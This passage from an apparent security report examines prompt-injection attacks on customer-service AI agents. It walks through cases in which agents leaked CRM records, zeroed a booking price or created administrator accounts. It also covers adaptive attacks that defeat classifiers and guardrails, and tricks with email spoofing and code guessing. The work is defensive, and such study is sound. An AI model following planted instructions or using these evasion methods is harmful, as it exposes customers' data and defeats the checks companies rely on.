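Tenable's test changed a number in a file. Tenable presents this as a free holiday, which assumes that no person or other system would have caught the change. A real travel company might calculate the charge in a separate payment system, or an employee might notice a booking priced at zero. But if the payment system takes its price from the same record, customers could use the agent to set their own prices.

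Tenable reports no change by Microsoft, and it's not clear that Microsoft had anything to repair, since the tools did what their permissions allowed. Tenable advises letting an agent write only to the fields its job requires, even if the company has to split its data into separate stores. A tool that accepts a booking number and new dates but no price would have prevented this attack, whatever the customer wrote.

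The example shop has the same mistake. Its issue_refund tool takes the refund amount from the model, so a customer who can steer the model can influence how much the shop pays.

### Demonstrations, live systems and crime

The seven attacks ran on vendors' real products, so other companies with the same settings could have been vulnerable. But Zenity attacked its own replica, Noma turned on the lead form for its research, and AppOmni and Tenable built their own test systems. The press describes Capsule's attacks as tests and proofs of concept, and SalesBleed as a disclosure by researchers.

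Two other cases, both the work of researchers rather than criminals, show that live systems contain such weaknesses. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire tested the agents of real companies, which paid them bounties, and Zenity obtained a confidential document from a Fortune 500 company's public agent.

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no well-documented public case of a criminal using prompt injection to take customer records from a customer-service agent. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded exploitation of ShareLeak as "none".

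The press reports describe only Capsule's own tests, but the OECD's monitor of AI incidents classifies the findings as realised harm and says that the vulnerabilities "were exploited in practice". The monitor labels that text as AI-generated. A story about a McDonald's chatbot that spread widely on social media in April 2026 was false.

In August 2025, criminals stole Salesforce customers' data through the connection to Drift, a chat app. They used stolen access tokens, so they didn't need to manipulate a model. Using a working credential is more dependable than persuading an agent one message at a time, which may partly explain the lack of confirmed cases of data theft through manipulated agents.

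Attacks may also have happened without anyone noticing. The employee in the PipeLeak test saw nothing unusual, and ShareLeak did not set off the data-loss software. An attack like Zenity's would leave an email from the company's own address among thousands of others. VentureBeat advised companies with agents that start on SharePoint forms to search their logs from 24 November 2025, when Capsule found the flaw, to 15 January 2026, when Microsoft fixed it. An attacker could have found the flaw earlier, so a careful search would start from the day the company switched the agent on.

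The lack of confirmed crimes is therefore only weak evidence that an agent is safe, and the demonstrations don't show how often criminals try to attack these agents. An operator can learn more by comparing its own agent with the seven that failed.

| Case and date made public | Who could write, and what started the agent | Tool, and how data left or changed | What the test showed | Vendor's response | Where it ran |
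|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's McKinsey replica, July 2025 | Anyone by email; each email started it | Salesforce record lookup; email to the attacker | A whole file of about 10 rows, then dozens of CRM records | Microsoft issued a fix, apparently a classifier, and paid $8,000 | Replica |
| ForcedLeak, September 2025 | Anyone by web form; an employee's request | CRM query; image request to a lapsed trusted domain | Leads' email addresses, number not given | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted web addresses | Researchers' own set-up |
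| ServiceNow agents, November 2025 | A user who could open tickets; an administrator's request | Record reading and updating by a second agent; copy into the attacker's ticket | One confidential ticket; in another test, an administrator role | ServiceNow called the behaviour intended and updated its documentation | Researcher's test system |
| Tenable's travel agent, December 2025 | Anyone posing as a customer; each chat message | Booking lookup and editing; chat reply | Three customers' card details; a price cut from $1,000 to $0 | None reported | Test agent with made-up data |
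| ShareLeak, April 2026 | Anyone by web form; each submission | SharePoint list lookup; Outlook email | Names, addresses and phone numbers, number not given | Microsoft patched it and assigned a CVE | Researchers' test |
| PipeLeak, April 2026 | Anyone by web form; an employee's request | Lead lookup; email | Multiple leads in bulk, with no limit reached | Salesforce called it configuration-specific, then made approval the default for email | Researchers' test |
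| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Anyone by web form; routine processing of the lead | Record query; DNS lookup | Company names and deal sizes, number not given | Salesforce fixed the gap in its trusted-address control | Researchers' demonstration |

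## How far models and filters can be relied on to resist

A company can try to make its agent resist hostile messages by writing stricter instructions, choosing a model whose developer trained it to ignore injected text, or adding a classifier to screen messages and replies. These measures are attractive because they don't require redesigning the agent's tools or permissions. But they only reduce the chance of a bad outcome, so the company needs to know by how much.

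Tests usually measure resistance by the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The best models' rates have fallen a long way since early 2025, but they vary so much between tests that a single figure means little unless the reader knows who attacked, how often and with what.

### Stricter instructions

The easiest defence to add is an instruction to the agent not to disclose other customers' details. In *CRMArena-Pro*, Salesforce researchers Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) measured how much this helps. They filled two Salesforce systems with about 84,000 invented records and gave agents running on nine different models access to them. Some requests were for information an agent should refuse to reveal, such as another customer's phone number or orders, internal sales figures, or unpublished pricing. Another model judged whether each reply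 was a refusal.

Under the standard instructions, no model refused more than 2.9% of the confidential requests, which contained no tricks, and several refused none. When the researchers added explicit guidelines telling the agents to decline, the refusal rate for single requests rose to between 1.7% and 62.9%, depending on the model. Seven of the nine models refused less often in conversations of several turns than they did for single requests. GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest refusal rate for single requests, dropped from 62.9% to 47.9%.

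Huang and colleagues also report that the guidelines made most agents worse at their ordinary work. In the longer conversations, Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from completing 26.1% of customer-facing tasks to 15.1%. Six other models lost about five percentage points or less, and two improved, with Llama 4 Maverick rising from 22.0% to 28.1%.

These models came out in 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages are out of date. They may also overstate the leaks, because the judge counted refusals, and an agent that didn't refuse might still have failed to find the record. But the test shows that an operator can't assume an agent will treat a record as confidential just because it belongs to someone else.

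Newer models are less likely to leak data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, describes tests in simulated workplaces with email and sales software, where ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, leaked data in 14.1% of tests, or 8.8% when given a written policy on when to ask for approval. Astra leaked data in 4.3% of tests without the policy and 4.5% with it, so the policy did not reduce its leaks, although it did reduce its unauthorised transactions.

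Operators can also structure the prompt to defend against injected text. Spotlighting marks trusted and untrusted text in the context window so the model can tell them apart. Microsoft uses it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so the model reads the request last.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested both, along with ten other published defences. The team included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to make models look weak. The defences' inventors had mostly tested them on fixed lists of known attacks, whereas Nasr's team used adaptive attacks. In the version they used most against agents, a program writes candidate texts, tries them on the defended agent, scores how close each came to succeeding,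 then rewrites the most promising ones and tries again.

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, but the adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. The researchers saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these defences and the kinds that worked without them.

### Training the model to ignore injected text

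A developer can train a model to resist hostile instructions by giving it tasks in which a document or tool result contains one, and rewarding it for finishing the original task. The operator gets this defence by choosing a model trained this way and has nothing to configure.

Training a model to resist attacks fails if the model learns to resist only the attacks it saw in training. Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed test, but Nasr and colleagues raised it to 96%. They point out that image-recognition researchers had the same problem years earlier. Training made those systems meaningfully more robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it trained. OpenAI now does something similar with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which may partly explain why its recent models resist attacks better than the ones Nasr's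 team tested.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran the largest public test of trained models under human attack with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking anonymous agents that had simulated tools. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios, including one in which a user got a medical assistant to disclose another patient's records. Automated judges assessed the attempts, and human experts heard appeals.

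The contestants made about 1.8 million attempts, and about 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. The success rate per session was 12.7%. Every model eventually failed on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted.

Attacks in the contestant's own messages succeeded in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks planted in outside material. For leaks of confidential information, the rates were 7.8% and 29.8%. This suggests that, for the example shop, an attack planted in a delivery note is more dangerous than one in a chat message. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the same pattern in a much newer model.

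Zou and colleagues then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models weren't consistently more resistant. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on less resistant ones, so an attacker can develop a message on one model and use it against a company that runs another.

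### What the 2026 system cards report

Models have improved considerably since then. According to TechFeed, Anthropic stopped using the benchmark from that competition because its models were scoring close to perfect. Anthropic built the replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. OpenAI reports results on a similar Gray Swan benchmark.

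The figures for Claude Opus 5 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as quoted in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The browser result comes from the same card, as reported in The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Test | Who published it | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, July 2026 | Anthropic | At least one success within 15 attempts | Claude Opus 5: 2.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
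| Gray Swan benchmark, September 2026 | OpenAI | At least one success within 15 attempts | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% |
| GPT-Red, attacks in outside material | OpenAI | Success per attack | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% |
| GPT-Red, attacks by the user | OpenAI | Success per attack | GPT-6 Astra: 0.01% |
| 129 browser scenarios | Anthropic | Success of attacks on a browser agent | Claude Opus 5: 0% |

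Opus 5 scored 2.0% in Anthropic's report and Astra scored 8.5% in OpenAI's, but these scores aren't directly comparable because the reports used different sets of attacks (1,130 in Anthropic's, by TechFeed's count, and 1,810 in OpenAI's). Both reports also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 20.0% in Anthropic's and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5's score was a tenth of Sol's and Astra's was about a third, so Opus 5 is probably the more resistant of the two, though this is a rough inference.

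The GPT-Red figures deserve less weight than Gray Swan's. OpenAI uses GPT-Red both to train its models and to test them, so a high score partly shows that the training worked on the attacks it used. Gray Swan's attacks came from external competitions.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, withstood all 200 attempts in a coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when it operated a computer screen. A customer-service agent is closest to the tool-use scenarios, but the headline figures combine these with the other two kinds. An operator choosing a cheaper model to handle 3,000 messages a day also can't assume it will match the flagship's score, as the smaller versions of GPT-5.6 did worse than Sol.

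The zero result for browser agents is impressive, but it applies only to Anthropic's own software and those 129 scenarios. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

### Classifiers that screen messages and replies

A classifier is separate from the agent's model and estimates the probability that an incoming message, a tool result or an outgoing reply is an attack. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the surrounding software can block the text, stop the agent or alert someone. The operator can add a classifier to an existing agent in an afternoon. The fix that Zenity attributed to Microsoft after the attack on Zenity's replica seems to have been a classifier.

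Salesforce's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes how the CRM company built a classifier to detect these attacks. Its researchers defined categories of attack, gathered examples from public collections and CRM prompts, and wrote synthetic examples to fill the gaps. They then trained the classifier, attacked it with an automated tool and retrained it on what they learned. Salesforce doesn't publish a detection rate. It describes scoring users' prompts, so a buyer should ask whether the classifier also reads CRM fields and tool results, where planted text arrives.

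Nasr and colleagues attacked four classifiers, including Google's Model Armor. Their adaptive attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three and 71% against the fourth. Many of the successful attack texts looked like routine office procedure. A classifier that receives such a text without its context can't easily distinguish it from a real instruction. Lowering the threshold for flagging texts would block more genuine customers.

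These rates come from a harsher test than most companies will face. The attacking program had access to the classifier's confidence score, which a stranger emailing a shop would not have. The team also ran a competition with more than 500 people, who beat every defence they faced, but the contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran. The results show that a determined attacker with good feedback can get past these classifiers, but the 90% figure is not an estimate of how often real attacks would succeed.

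*Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, by the security company PromptArmor, demonstrates an attack on a more ordinary set-up, a sales workflow in OpenAI's Agent Builder, a tool for people who don't write code. One agent read submissions from a public Google form, another fetched recent leads and contacts from Salesforce, and a third could send email. The researchers posed as a business partner in a form submission, and the third agent emailed them the Salesforce records.

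They then put OpenAI's guardrail, which uses a language model to check data for attacks and returns "passed" or "failed", in front of the third agent. They kept its default settings, which were a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, and a confidence threshold of 70%. The guardrail returned "passed" on data that contained the planted text. PromptArmor attributes this to the guardrail itself being a language model, which text can mislead just as it misleads the agent.

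Earlier in the workflow, the agent that read the forms identified the attack in its reasoning and decided not to follow it. It still passed the text on word for word, because its task was to forward submissions. A model's resistance therefore protects only that model's own actions, unless the workflow lets it stop the process.

PromptArmor, which sells protection against this kind of risk, reports a demonstration but no success rate, so the case doesn't show how often the guardrail fails. A stronger model might have caught the text. But OpenAI doesn't dispute the underlying weakness, and it already advised builders to combine the guardrail with human approval and other measures.

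Classifiers do better in Anthropic's tests of its browser agent, which used an automated attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic found that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones, so the quality of the filter matters a great deal. However, the attacker combined known techniques, and its attacks, unlike those of Nasr's team, were not designed to defeat the particular safeguards being tested.

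### What repeated attempts do to a small failure rate

An attacker can write to a public customer-service agent as often as they like. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 500 attempts |
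|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3% | 18% | 63% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99% |
| 5% | 54% | over 99% | almost 100% |

The top row is roughly the per-attempt rate in the best results of 2026. Five hundred hostile messages spread over a week would add about 2.4% to the shop's normal 21,000, an increase that might not stand out.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overstate or understate the risk. It overstates the risk when some situations are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an agent fails 10% of the time in a tenth of situations and never fails in the rest. A single attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts in each situation will succeed in only about 10% of situations. Repeating a failed message may also achieve very little.

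The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for attacks on that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would be 38% after ten, which is close to the measured figure, and 99% after 100, which is far too high. A company benefits if its agent happens to be in a resistant situation, but it has no easy way of knowing whether it is.

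The formula underestimates the attacker's chances when they can learn from each reply what the agent will and won't do, because later attempts can then be better than earlier ones. Nasr's team raised success rates from 1% or 2% to above 95% this way. The attacker can also reuse a wording that works. In the earlier worst case, where each message returned 100 records, copying the shop's whole database took 2,000 messages. An attacker who needed 500 attempts to find a reliable wording would need 2,500 messages in total, which isn't much of an obstacle.

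### Whether 99% is good enough

The case for filters is that they make attacks slower and easier to notice. In September 2025, the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest in attacking AI systems. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of the 217 active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last task, which had several layers of defence. Most of these fairly keen players failed or gave up, and casual attackers would probably give up sooner. Nasr and colleagues defeated every classifier they tried, but still call classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

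A filter also produces alerts. If it catches 90% of attempts, an attacker has only a 1% chance of getting two messages past it in a row, so anyone experimenting on the live agent will almost certainly trigger an alert. Alerts help only if someone responds to them. If the filter also flagged 1% of genuine messages, and one message in 10,000 were hostile, the company would get about 100 false alarms for every real attack. An attacker can also experiment on a copy of the product, like Zenity's replica, and send the company only the message that worked.

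Willison thinks success rates are the wrong way to judge a defence. In September 2025 he criticised an *Economist* article that urged AI engineers to copy the Victorians, who overbuilt their bridges because they could not trust their iron. He accepts the comparison for software reliability in general but rejects it for security, where he says "99% is a failing grade". Attackers search for the 1% of messages that get through, so a defence does not fail at random as poor iron does.

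He is right about an agent like the shop's. With 200,000 records behind a single service account, one successful attack could be a disaster, and a filter may do little to reduce that risk. In VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attacker's chance of success after 200 attempts on the agent operating a computer screen from 78.6% to 57.1%. A 99% filter would be much more useful on an agent that could read only the current customer's orders, because the 1% of attacks that got through might expose a delivery date the customer already knew.

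## Establishing which customer is writing

A company can restrict an agent to the current customer's orders only if it knows who the current customer is. The example shop does not establish this, so whoever writes the message can choose which customer the agent treats as the current one.

The model can't tell which customer is writing, because it can judge only by text the sender supplied. A stranger who knows a customer's name, postcode and last order can write exactly what that customer would. A more capable model would not help much, since an experienced employee reading the same message couldn't tell who sent it either.

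Before running the model, the shop's software should use ordinary code to check evidence that a sender can't make up, such as a login session or a code sent to the customer's phone. If the evidence points to exactly one customer, the software attaches a verified customer ID to the conversation, which comes from this check and not from the model. It also records how the customer proved their identity and when that proof expires. It stores all this outside the context window so that no message can alter it, and the tools read the customer ID from there.

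If the evidence matches no customer, or matches two who share an address, the software assigns no customer ID to the conversation and the agent answers only general questions. In an email thread, the software has to repeat the check for every message because each may come from a different person.

### How much each kind of check proves

A logged-in session is the strongest of the usual checks. The customer signs in on the shop's website, and the site's own code links each chat message to that account. The session proves that the writer got through the login, which a thief with a stolen password can also do. A session should be enough for customers to see their own orders and make routine changes. A further check is sensible before changing the email address or phone number on the account, because a thief who changes those can lock the customer out.

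A one-time code shows that someone can read a particular mailbox or phone at that moment. The software must send it to an address or number already on file, never to one given in the conversation. Ordinary software must also check the code the customer enters, because a model given the correct code might reveal it or accept a wrong one. Each code should work for only one request and only for a few minutes. The message containing it should name the request, so that a customer who is being tricked into passing the code on has a chance to notice. AppOmni recommends authenticator apps over text messages, because criminals can take over a phone number by having it moved to another SIM card.

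An authenticated email is weaker evidence of which customer is writing. It is enough for the agent to share a parcel's delivery date, but not to change an address.

A matching caller ID should not give a caller access to private information. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe matching the caller's number as one of the most common checks in automated phone systems and also the least secure, because callers can fake the number. The shop could still use the number to guess which account to send a one-time code to.

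### What an email proves about its sender

An email has two sender addresses. Mail programs display the one in the From field, which is supposed to identify the author under the standard for message layout, *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008). The sender's software fills in this field and can put any address there. The sending server gives the other address, called the envelope sender, to the receiving server during delivery. The two often differ for innocent reasons, for example when a company sends its newsletter through a mailing service.

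Receiving servers use three checks to decide whether a message comes from the domain it claims (the part of the address after the @).

| Check | What the receiving server does | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | Looks up which servers the envelope sender's domain has authorised, and checks that the sending server is one of them | The envelope sender's domain allows this server to send its mail |
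| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | Checks a cryptographic signature on the message against a key that the signing domain publishes | A server holding that domain's private key sent the message |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) | Checks that a domain which passed SPF or DKIM matches the domain in the From field | The owner of the From domain authorised its use in this message |

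SPF and DKIM alone do not verify the From address, which is the one the agent sees. Anyone can register a domain, authorise a server for it and sign the mail, as Herr and Levine (2026) point out in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*. An attacker's message can therefore pass both checks with a customer's address in the From field. DMARC was designed to catch this. The IETF, which sets internet standards, moved it to its standards track in May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026).

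A DMARC pass verifies only the domain in the sender's address. Herr and Levine state that the checks don't validate the part before the @. If a customer uses a large mail provider, a pass shows that the provider authorised the message, but the shop has to trust the provider to stop one user from writing as another. DMARC also ignores the display name beside the address, and it doesn't catch a domain that resembles the real one.

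A message can reach the inbox without passing DMARC. A domain's owner can ask receivers to reject mail that fails, but the standard forbids them to reject a message for that reason alone, because legitimate mail can fail too. Forwarding usually breaks SPF, and mailing lists cause similar problems. The shop's code must therefore read the DMARC result that its own mail server recorded and ignore any result that came with the message, since the sender could have written it. If the message failed, or the domain has no DMARC policy, the agent should treat the sender as unverified and offer a login link. It shouldn't call the message fraudulent, because that would insult a fair number of real customers.

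A DMARC pass based on SPF is weaker evidence than one based on DKIM, because many domain owners authorise very broad ranges of servers to send their mail, and outsiders may be able to use some of them. The working group behind the new standard discussed dropping SPF from DMARC but couldn't agree. A shop that wants better evidence can count only passes based on DKIM.

### Forged senders and mismatched addresses

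Ayoub and De Ceukelaire published their work in September 2026 through Intigriti, a company that runs bug-bounty programmes. Their simplest finding about sender identity was that some agents accepted a forged From address as proof. One chatbot let customers continue a chat by email. When the researchers emailed it with a victim's address in the From field, it treated them as the victim. They used this to make it send the victim a phishing message from the company's real support address. No email check would have caught the message, because the company did send it.

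The remedy is to attach a customer ID to an email only after the email passes DMARC. Some agents could also edit profiles or read billing statements, which makes a forged sender much more dangerous.

Email checks did screen messages to another group of agents, but the check and the agent used different addresses from the same message. The message named both the attacker and the victim as authors. It passed because the check used the attacker's address. The agent then used the victim's address to look up an account, and the answer went to the attacker.

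The flaw is real, but the write-up's explanation is partly wrong. According to the write-up, a message may have several From headers, SPF and DKIM both validate the envelope sender, and SPF ran on the first From address. Under the current standard, a message has exactly one From field. If that field lists several addresses, a separate Sender field must name whoever transmitted the message. SPF doesn't read the From field, and DKIM validates a signature, not the envelope sender. Most likely, SPF passed because the attacker's own domain was in the envelope, and the company's system treated that as a pass for the whole message.

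The correction matters because a company that thought SPF covered the From address would conclude that an SPF pass was enough, when it needs the match that DMARC adds. DMARC also has a gap, because normal validation stops if the From field contains more than one domain, and the standard lets the receiver decide how to handle the message. The rule counts domains, not addresses, so two addresses at the same mail provider might not trigger it. The shop should not give an ID to any email with more than one From address, since honest customers almost never send one.

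The software must also look up the customer using the same address that it checked, and send the answer to the address on file. Under Resnick's standard, replies go by default to the From address unless the message has a Reply-To field, which can name any address. The agent in this case replied to the Sender address, which the standard doesn't call for, but an agent that followed the standard could still send a customer's data to an address the attacker chose. The company also has to control whether replies go to people copied on the message.

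### Genuine emails that the customer never meant to send

An email can pass every check and still not be a request from the customer. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found that an attacker could forge a message from a company's support address, put an instruction in the subject line, and send it to a customer with an out-of-office reply switched on. Automatic replies often repeat the subject line of the message they answer, so the customer's mail system sent the instruction to the company. The reply passed DMARC because it came from the customer's mailbox.

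The shop's software should check for the label that most mail systems put on automatic replies and keep those messages away from the agent. Some systems omit the label, so this won't catch every automatic reply. The shop can also ask receivers to reject unauthenticated mail that claims to come from its own domain, which makes the forged message less likely to reach the customer.

The more dependable remedy is never to let an email alone authorise a change. A login or a one-time code requires the customer to act deliberately, which an out-of-office reply can't do. This is the main reason to rank authenticated email below a one-time code, even when the code goes to the same mailbox.

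### One address, two readings

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe an attacker who, unlike those in the cases above, proves their own identity honestly and still gets another customer's data. The standard for email addresses permits some text that mail systems ignore during delivery, and the researchers put a victim's address in that part of their own. The mail system used only the attacker's address, so verification succeeded. The agent then pasted the full address as entered into a request to the customer database, which interpreted the ignored part as a second address and returned the victim's profile.

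The researchers say that neither program was technically wrong, which is fair as far as reading the address goes. The mistake was to paste a stranger's text into a request, much as in SQL injection, and the fix is similar. The software should convert the address to a standard form once, reject unusual addresses, and look up the customer with that form. After that, it should always pass the customer number instead of the address. If a program has to put an address in a web request, it should encode it so that the receiving system treats it as a single value.

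### Attempt limits that reset

One-time codes are short, so they are secure only if the number of guesses is limited. Three guesses at a six-digit code have a three-in-a-million chance of success. One of the agents in the research required an emailed code before it would change a phone number, and it allowed three guesses for each email address. But it counted guesses against the address as typed, so the researchers got three more each time they wrote the same address differently.

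With 100,000 versions of the address, an attacker could make 300,000 different guesses and would have a 30% chance of guessing a six-digit code that never changed. If the system replaced the code after every three guesses, the chance would still be about 26% (1 − (1 − 3/1,000,000)^100,000), so Ayoub and De Ceukelaire seem too optimistic when they say that issuing a new code for each attempt makes the trick futile. New codes help mainly because the system sends the customer a message with each one, and somebody should notice long before the 100,000th message.

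The limit on guesses can also reset when the attacker changes channel. A company may count guesses properly in chat but let a caller to its automated phone line hang up and start again. Some phone lines ask security questions instead, and the researchers took over one account by guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number, for which there are only 10,000 possibilities. If the phone line reads out or accepts an emailed code, the same code may also stay valid from one call to the next.

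The shop should count failed attempts against the customer's account, across email, chat and any channel it adds later, and cancel the code when the limit is reached. A hard lock would let a stranger lock customers out by entering wrong codes on purpose, so it is better to block further codes for a few hours and leave the website login working.

### BodySnatcher: a shared key and an email address

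In October 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, who had earlier got ServiceNow's agents to recruit each other, found a worse problem that he called BodySnatcher. An outsider who had never logged in could act as any user of a company's ServiceNow system, including an administrator, by using that user's email address.

ServiceNow lets outside programs such as Slack pass messages to its chatbot. To establish who is writing, the outside program presents a secret key to show that it is a permitted connection, and ServiceNow then links the person using it to a ServiceNow account. For the connections that ServiceNow added for AI agents, the key was identical in every customer's system, and the linking step required only an email address. Anyone who had learned the key could therefore supply an administrator's address and skip the customer's usual login, including any second factor.

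AppOmni says this alone was fairly minor. The attacker could send messages in someone else's name but couldn't see the answers, so the main danger was tricking support staff. The agents made it serious, because Costello found that the same connection could start any active agent, even one the company had not deployed to a chat channel. ServiceNow shipped one example agent that could create records in any table. Costello had it create a user and give that user the administrator role. He then reset the password and logged in.

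The agent asked for confirmation before each change. Costello couldn't see the question, but he knew it would come, so he sent the approval, and the agent accepted it as the administrator's. An approval step gives little protection if the system hasn't verified who is approving. Resistance to prompt injection would not have helped either, because the agent was following instructions it treated as its own user's.

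AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow, calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. ServiceNow itself confirms the central finding. Its advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform* (2026), says the flaw could let an unauthenticated user "impersonate another user" and do whatever that user was allowed to do. The article also reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and the vulnerability database GCVE lists exploitation as "none".

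On 30 October 2025, a week after Costello's report, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosts by changing the keys and removing the example agent. Companies that run the software themselves have to install the update. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the public entry for the flaw, appeared on 12 January 2026.

AppOmni warns that companies can recreate the same weakness in their own connections and recommends requiring a second factor whenever a system links an outside identity to an account. In ServiceNow, this requires both changing the setting and having the linking script carry out the check. A shop's chat window can have a simpler version of the flaw if the agent relies on the customer's browser to identify who is writing, because anyone who can edit what the browser sends can pose as another customer. The website's server should supply the customer's ID from the login session instead.

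### What each sender may ask the shop's agent for

The example shop can turn all this into a rule for each kind of request. In these rules, a sender is email-authenticated if their message passed DMARC, has a single From address that belongs to exactly one customer on file, and is not an automatic reply.

| Request | Unverified sender | Email-authenticated sender | Logged-in customer |
|---|---|---|---|
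| Returns policy, opening hours, product questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delivery date of a parcel | No; the agent sends a login link | Yes, for their own orders, without the delivery address | Yes, for their own orders |
| Order history, addresses and delivery notes | No | Only after a one-time code | Yes, their own |
| Refund | No | Only after a one-time code | Yes, for their own orders and within the shop's limits |
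| New delivery address | No | Only after a one-time code | Yes, with a notice to the contact details on file |
| New email address or phone number | No | No; the customer must log in | Only after a one-time code to the existing contact details |
| Anything about another customer | No | No | No |

The shop's code has to enforce the table, because if the operator only writes it into the agent's instructions, the decision goes back to the model.

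Identity checks mostly inconvenience customers who write by email and want more than a delivery date. If they checked out as guests and have no account, the shop can send a one-time code to the email address on the order. A customer who has lost access to both the account and the mailbox needs help from an employee. The employee should ask for evidence at least as strong as the agent would, such as proof of control over the payment card, because an attacker who fails with the agent will probably try the staff next.

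## Limiting which records the agent can read

The shop's table of permitted requests doesn't protect customers while the agent's service account can read all 200,000 customer records. Copying the table into the prompt doesn't help, because prompt instructions don't change the account's permissions. In Agentforce, the permissions of the agent's user account determine which data it can access, according to Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks*.

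Under the formal definition in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), the confused-deputy problem covers every record that the agent's account may read but the current customer may not. If a customer who writes to a shop may see one contact record and the agent can read 200,000, the other 199,999 are open to misuse. While handling that customer's message, the agent should be able to read only the record the customer may see.

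### Whose permissions the agent uses

The shop's agent uses one broad service account for everyone. This is the easiest arrangement to build, and some companies adopt it without deliberately choosing it. Where an agent runs has no bearing on whose records it should read, but according to a write-up from the conference organiser AI Engineer, start-ups in the Y Combinator programme often assumed that an agent should get a server's permissions because it runs on one.

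An agent can also run on the credentials of the employee who built it, as Copilot Studio allows. That employee's access is based on their own job, so it may include records unrelated to customer service. Their access also changes when they move to another team.

The safer arrangement is delegated access, in which the agent gets only the permissions of the person it is serving. AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* compares three ways to connect an agent to Salesforce:

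- The agent logs in as a service account and has to filter the results itself. AWS calls broad credentials with a filter in the application a single point of failure.
- The user approves the connection in a browser, and Salesforce then enforces that user's access. This doesn't suit an agent that works in the background.
- The platform exchanges proof of the user's login for a Salesforce token that carries only that user's permissions. The user doesn't have to approve anything again.

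With the token exchange, the agent can request all sales opportunities from Salesforce and get back only the ones the logged-in user may see. The model can't obtain another person's token, because the platform issues tokens only for that user.

AWS's example serves employees in sales and finance, who have Salesforce accounts, but a shop's customers usually don't have them. The shop can get the same effect by having its own server issue a token that names the verified customer, and making its tools accept only that token. In *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Brauchler (2025) calls this "pinning". The back end attaches the user's authorisation to each tool call and never puts it in the context window.

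Broad service accounts have already caused security problems in working systems. *Confused Deputies in Slack*, a poster by Beede at the DEF CON 34 security conference, describes a month-long red-team test (a series of authorised attacks) on two agents that employees used through the chat program Slack. The agents acted with the permissions of over-privileged service accounts instead of those of the person asking. In threads with several participants, an agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Beede also got an agent to disclose part of a service account's credentials, and found that access to GitHub, a code-hosting site, continued after it had been explicitly disconnected.

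These agents served staff, and Beede's abstract doesn't give the number of attempts, so the test doesn't show how often such attacks work. Two of the findings still apply to a public agent. If a second person joins an email thread, the software should check who they are and start a new context window, because the old one still contains the first customer's orders. After disconnecting a tool, an administrator should try to use the old connection to confirm that it no longer works.

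### Rebuilding the order tool

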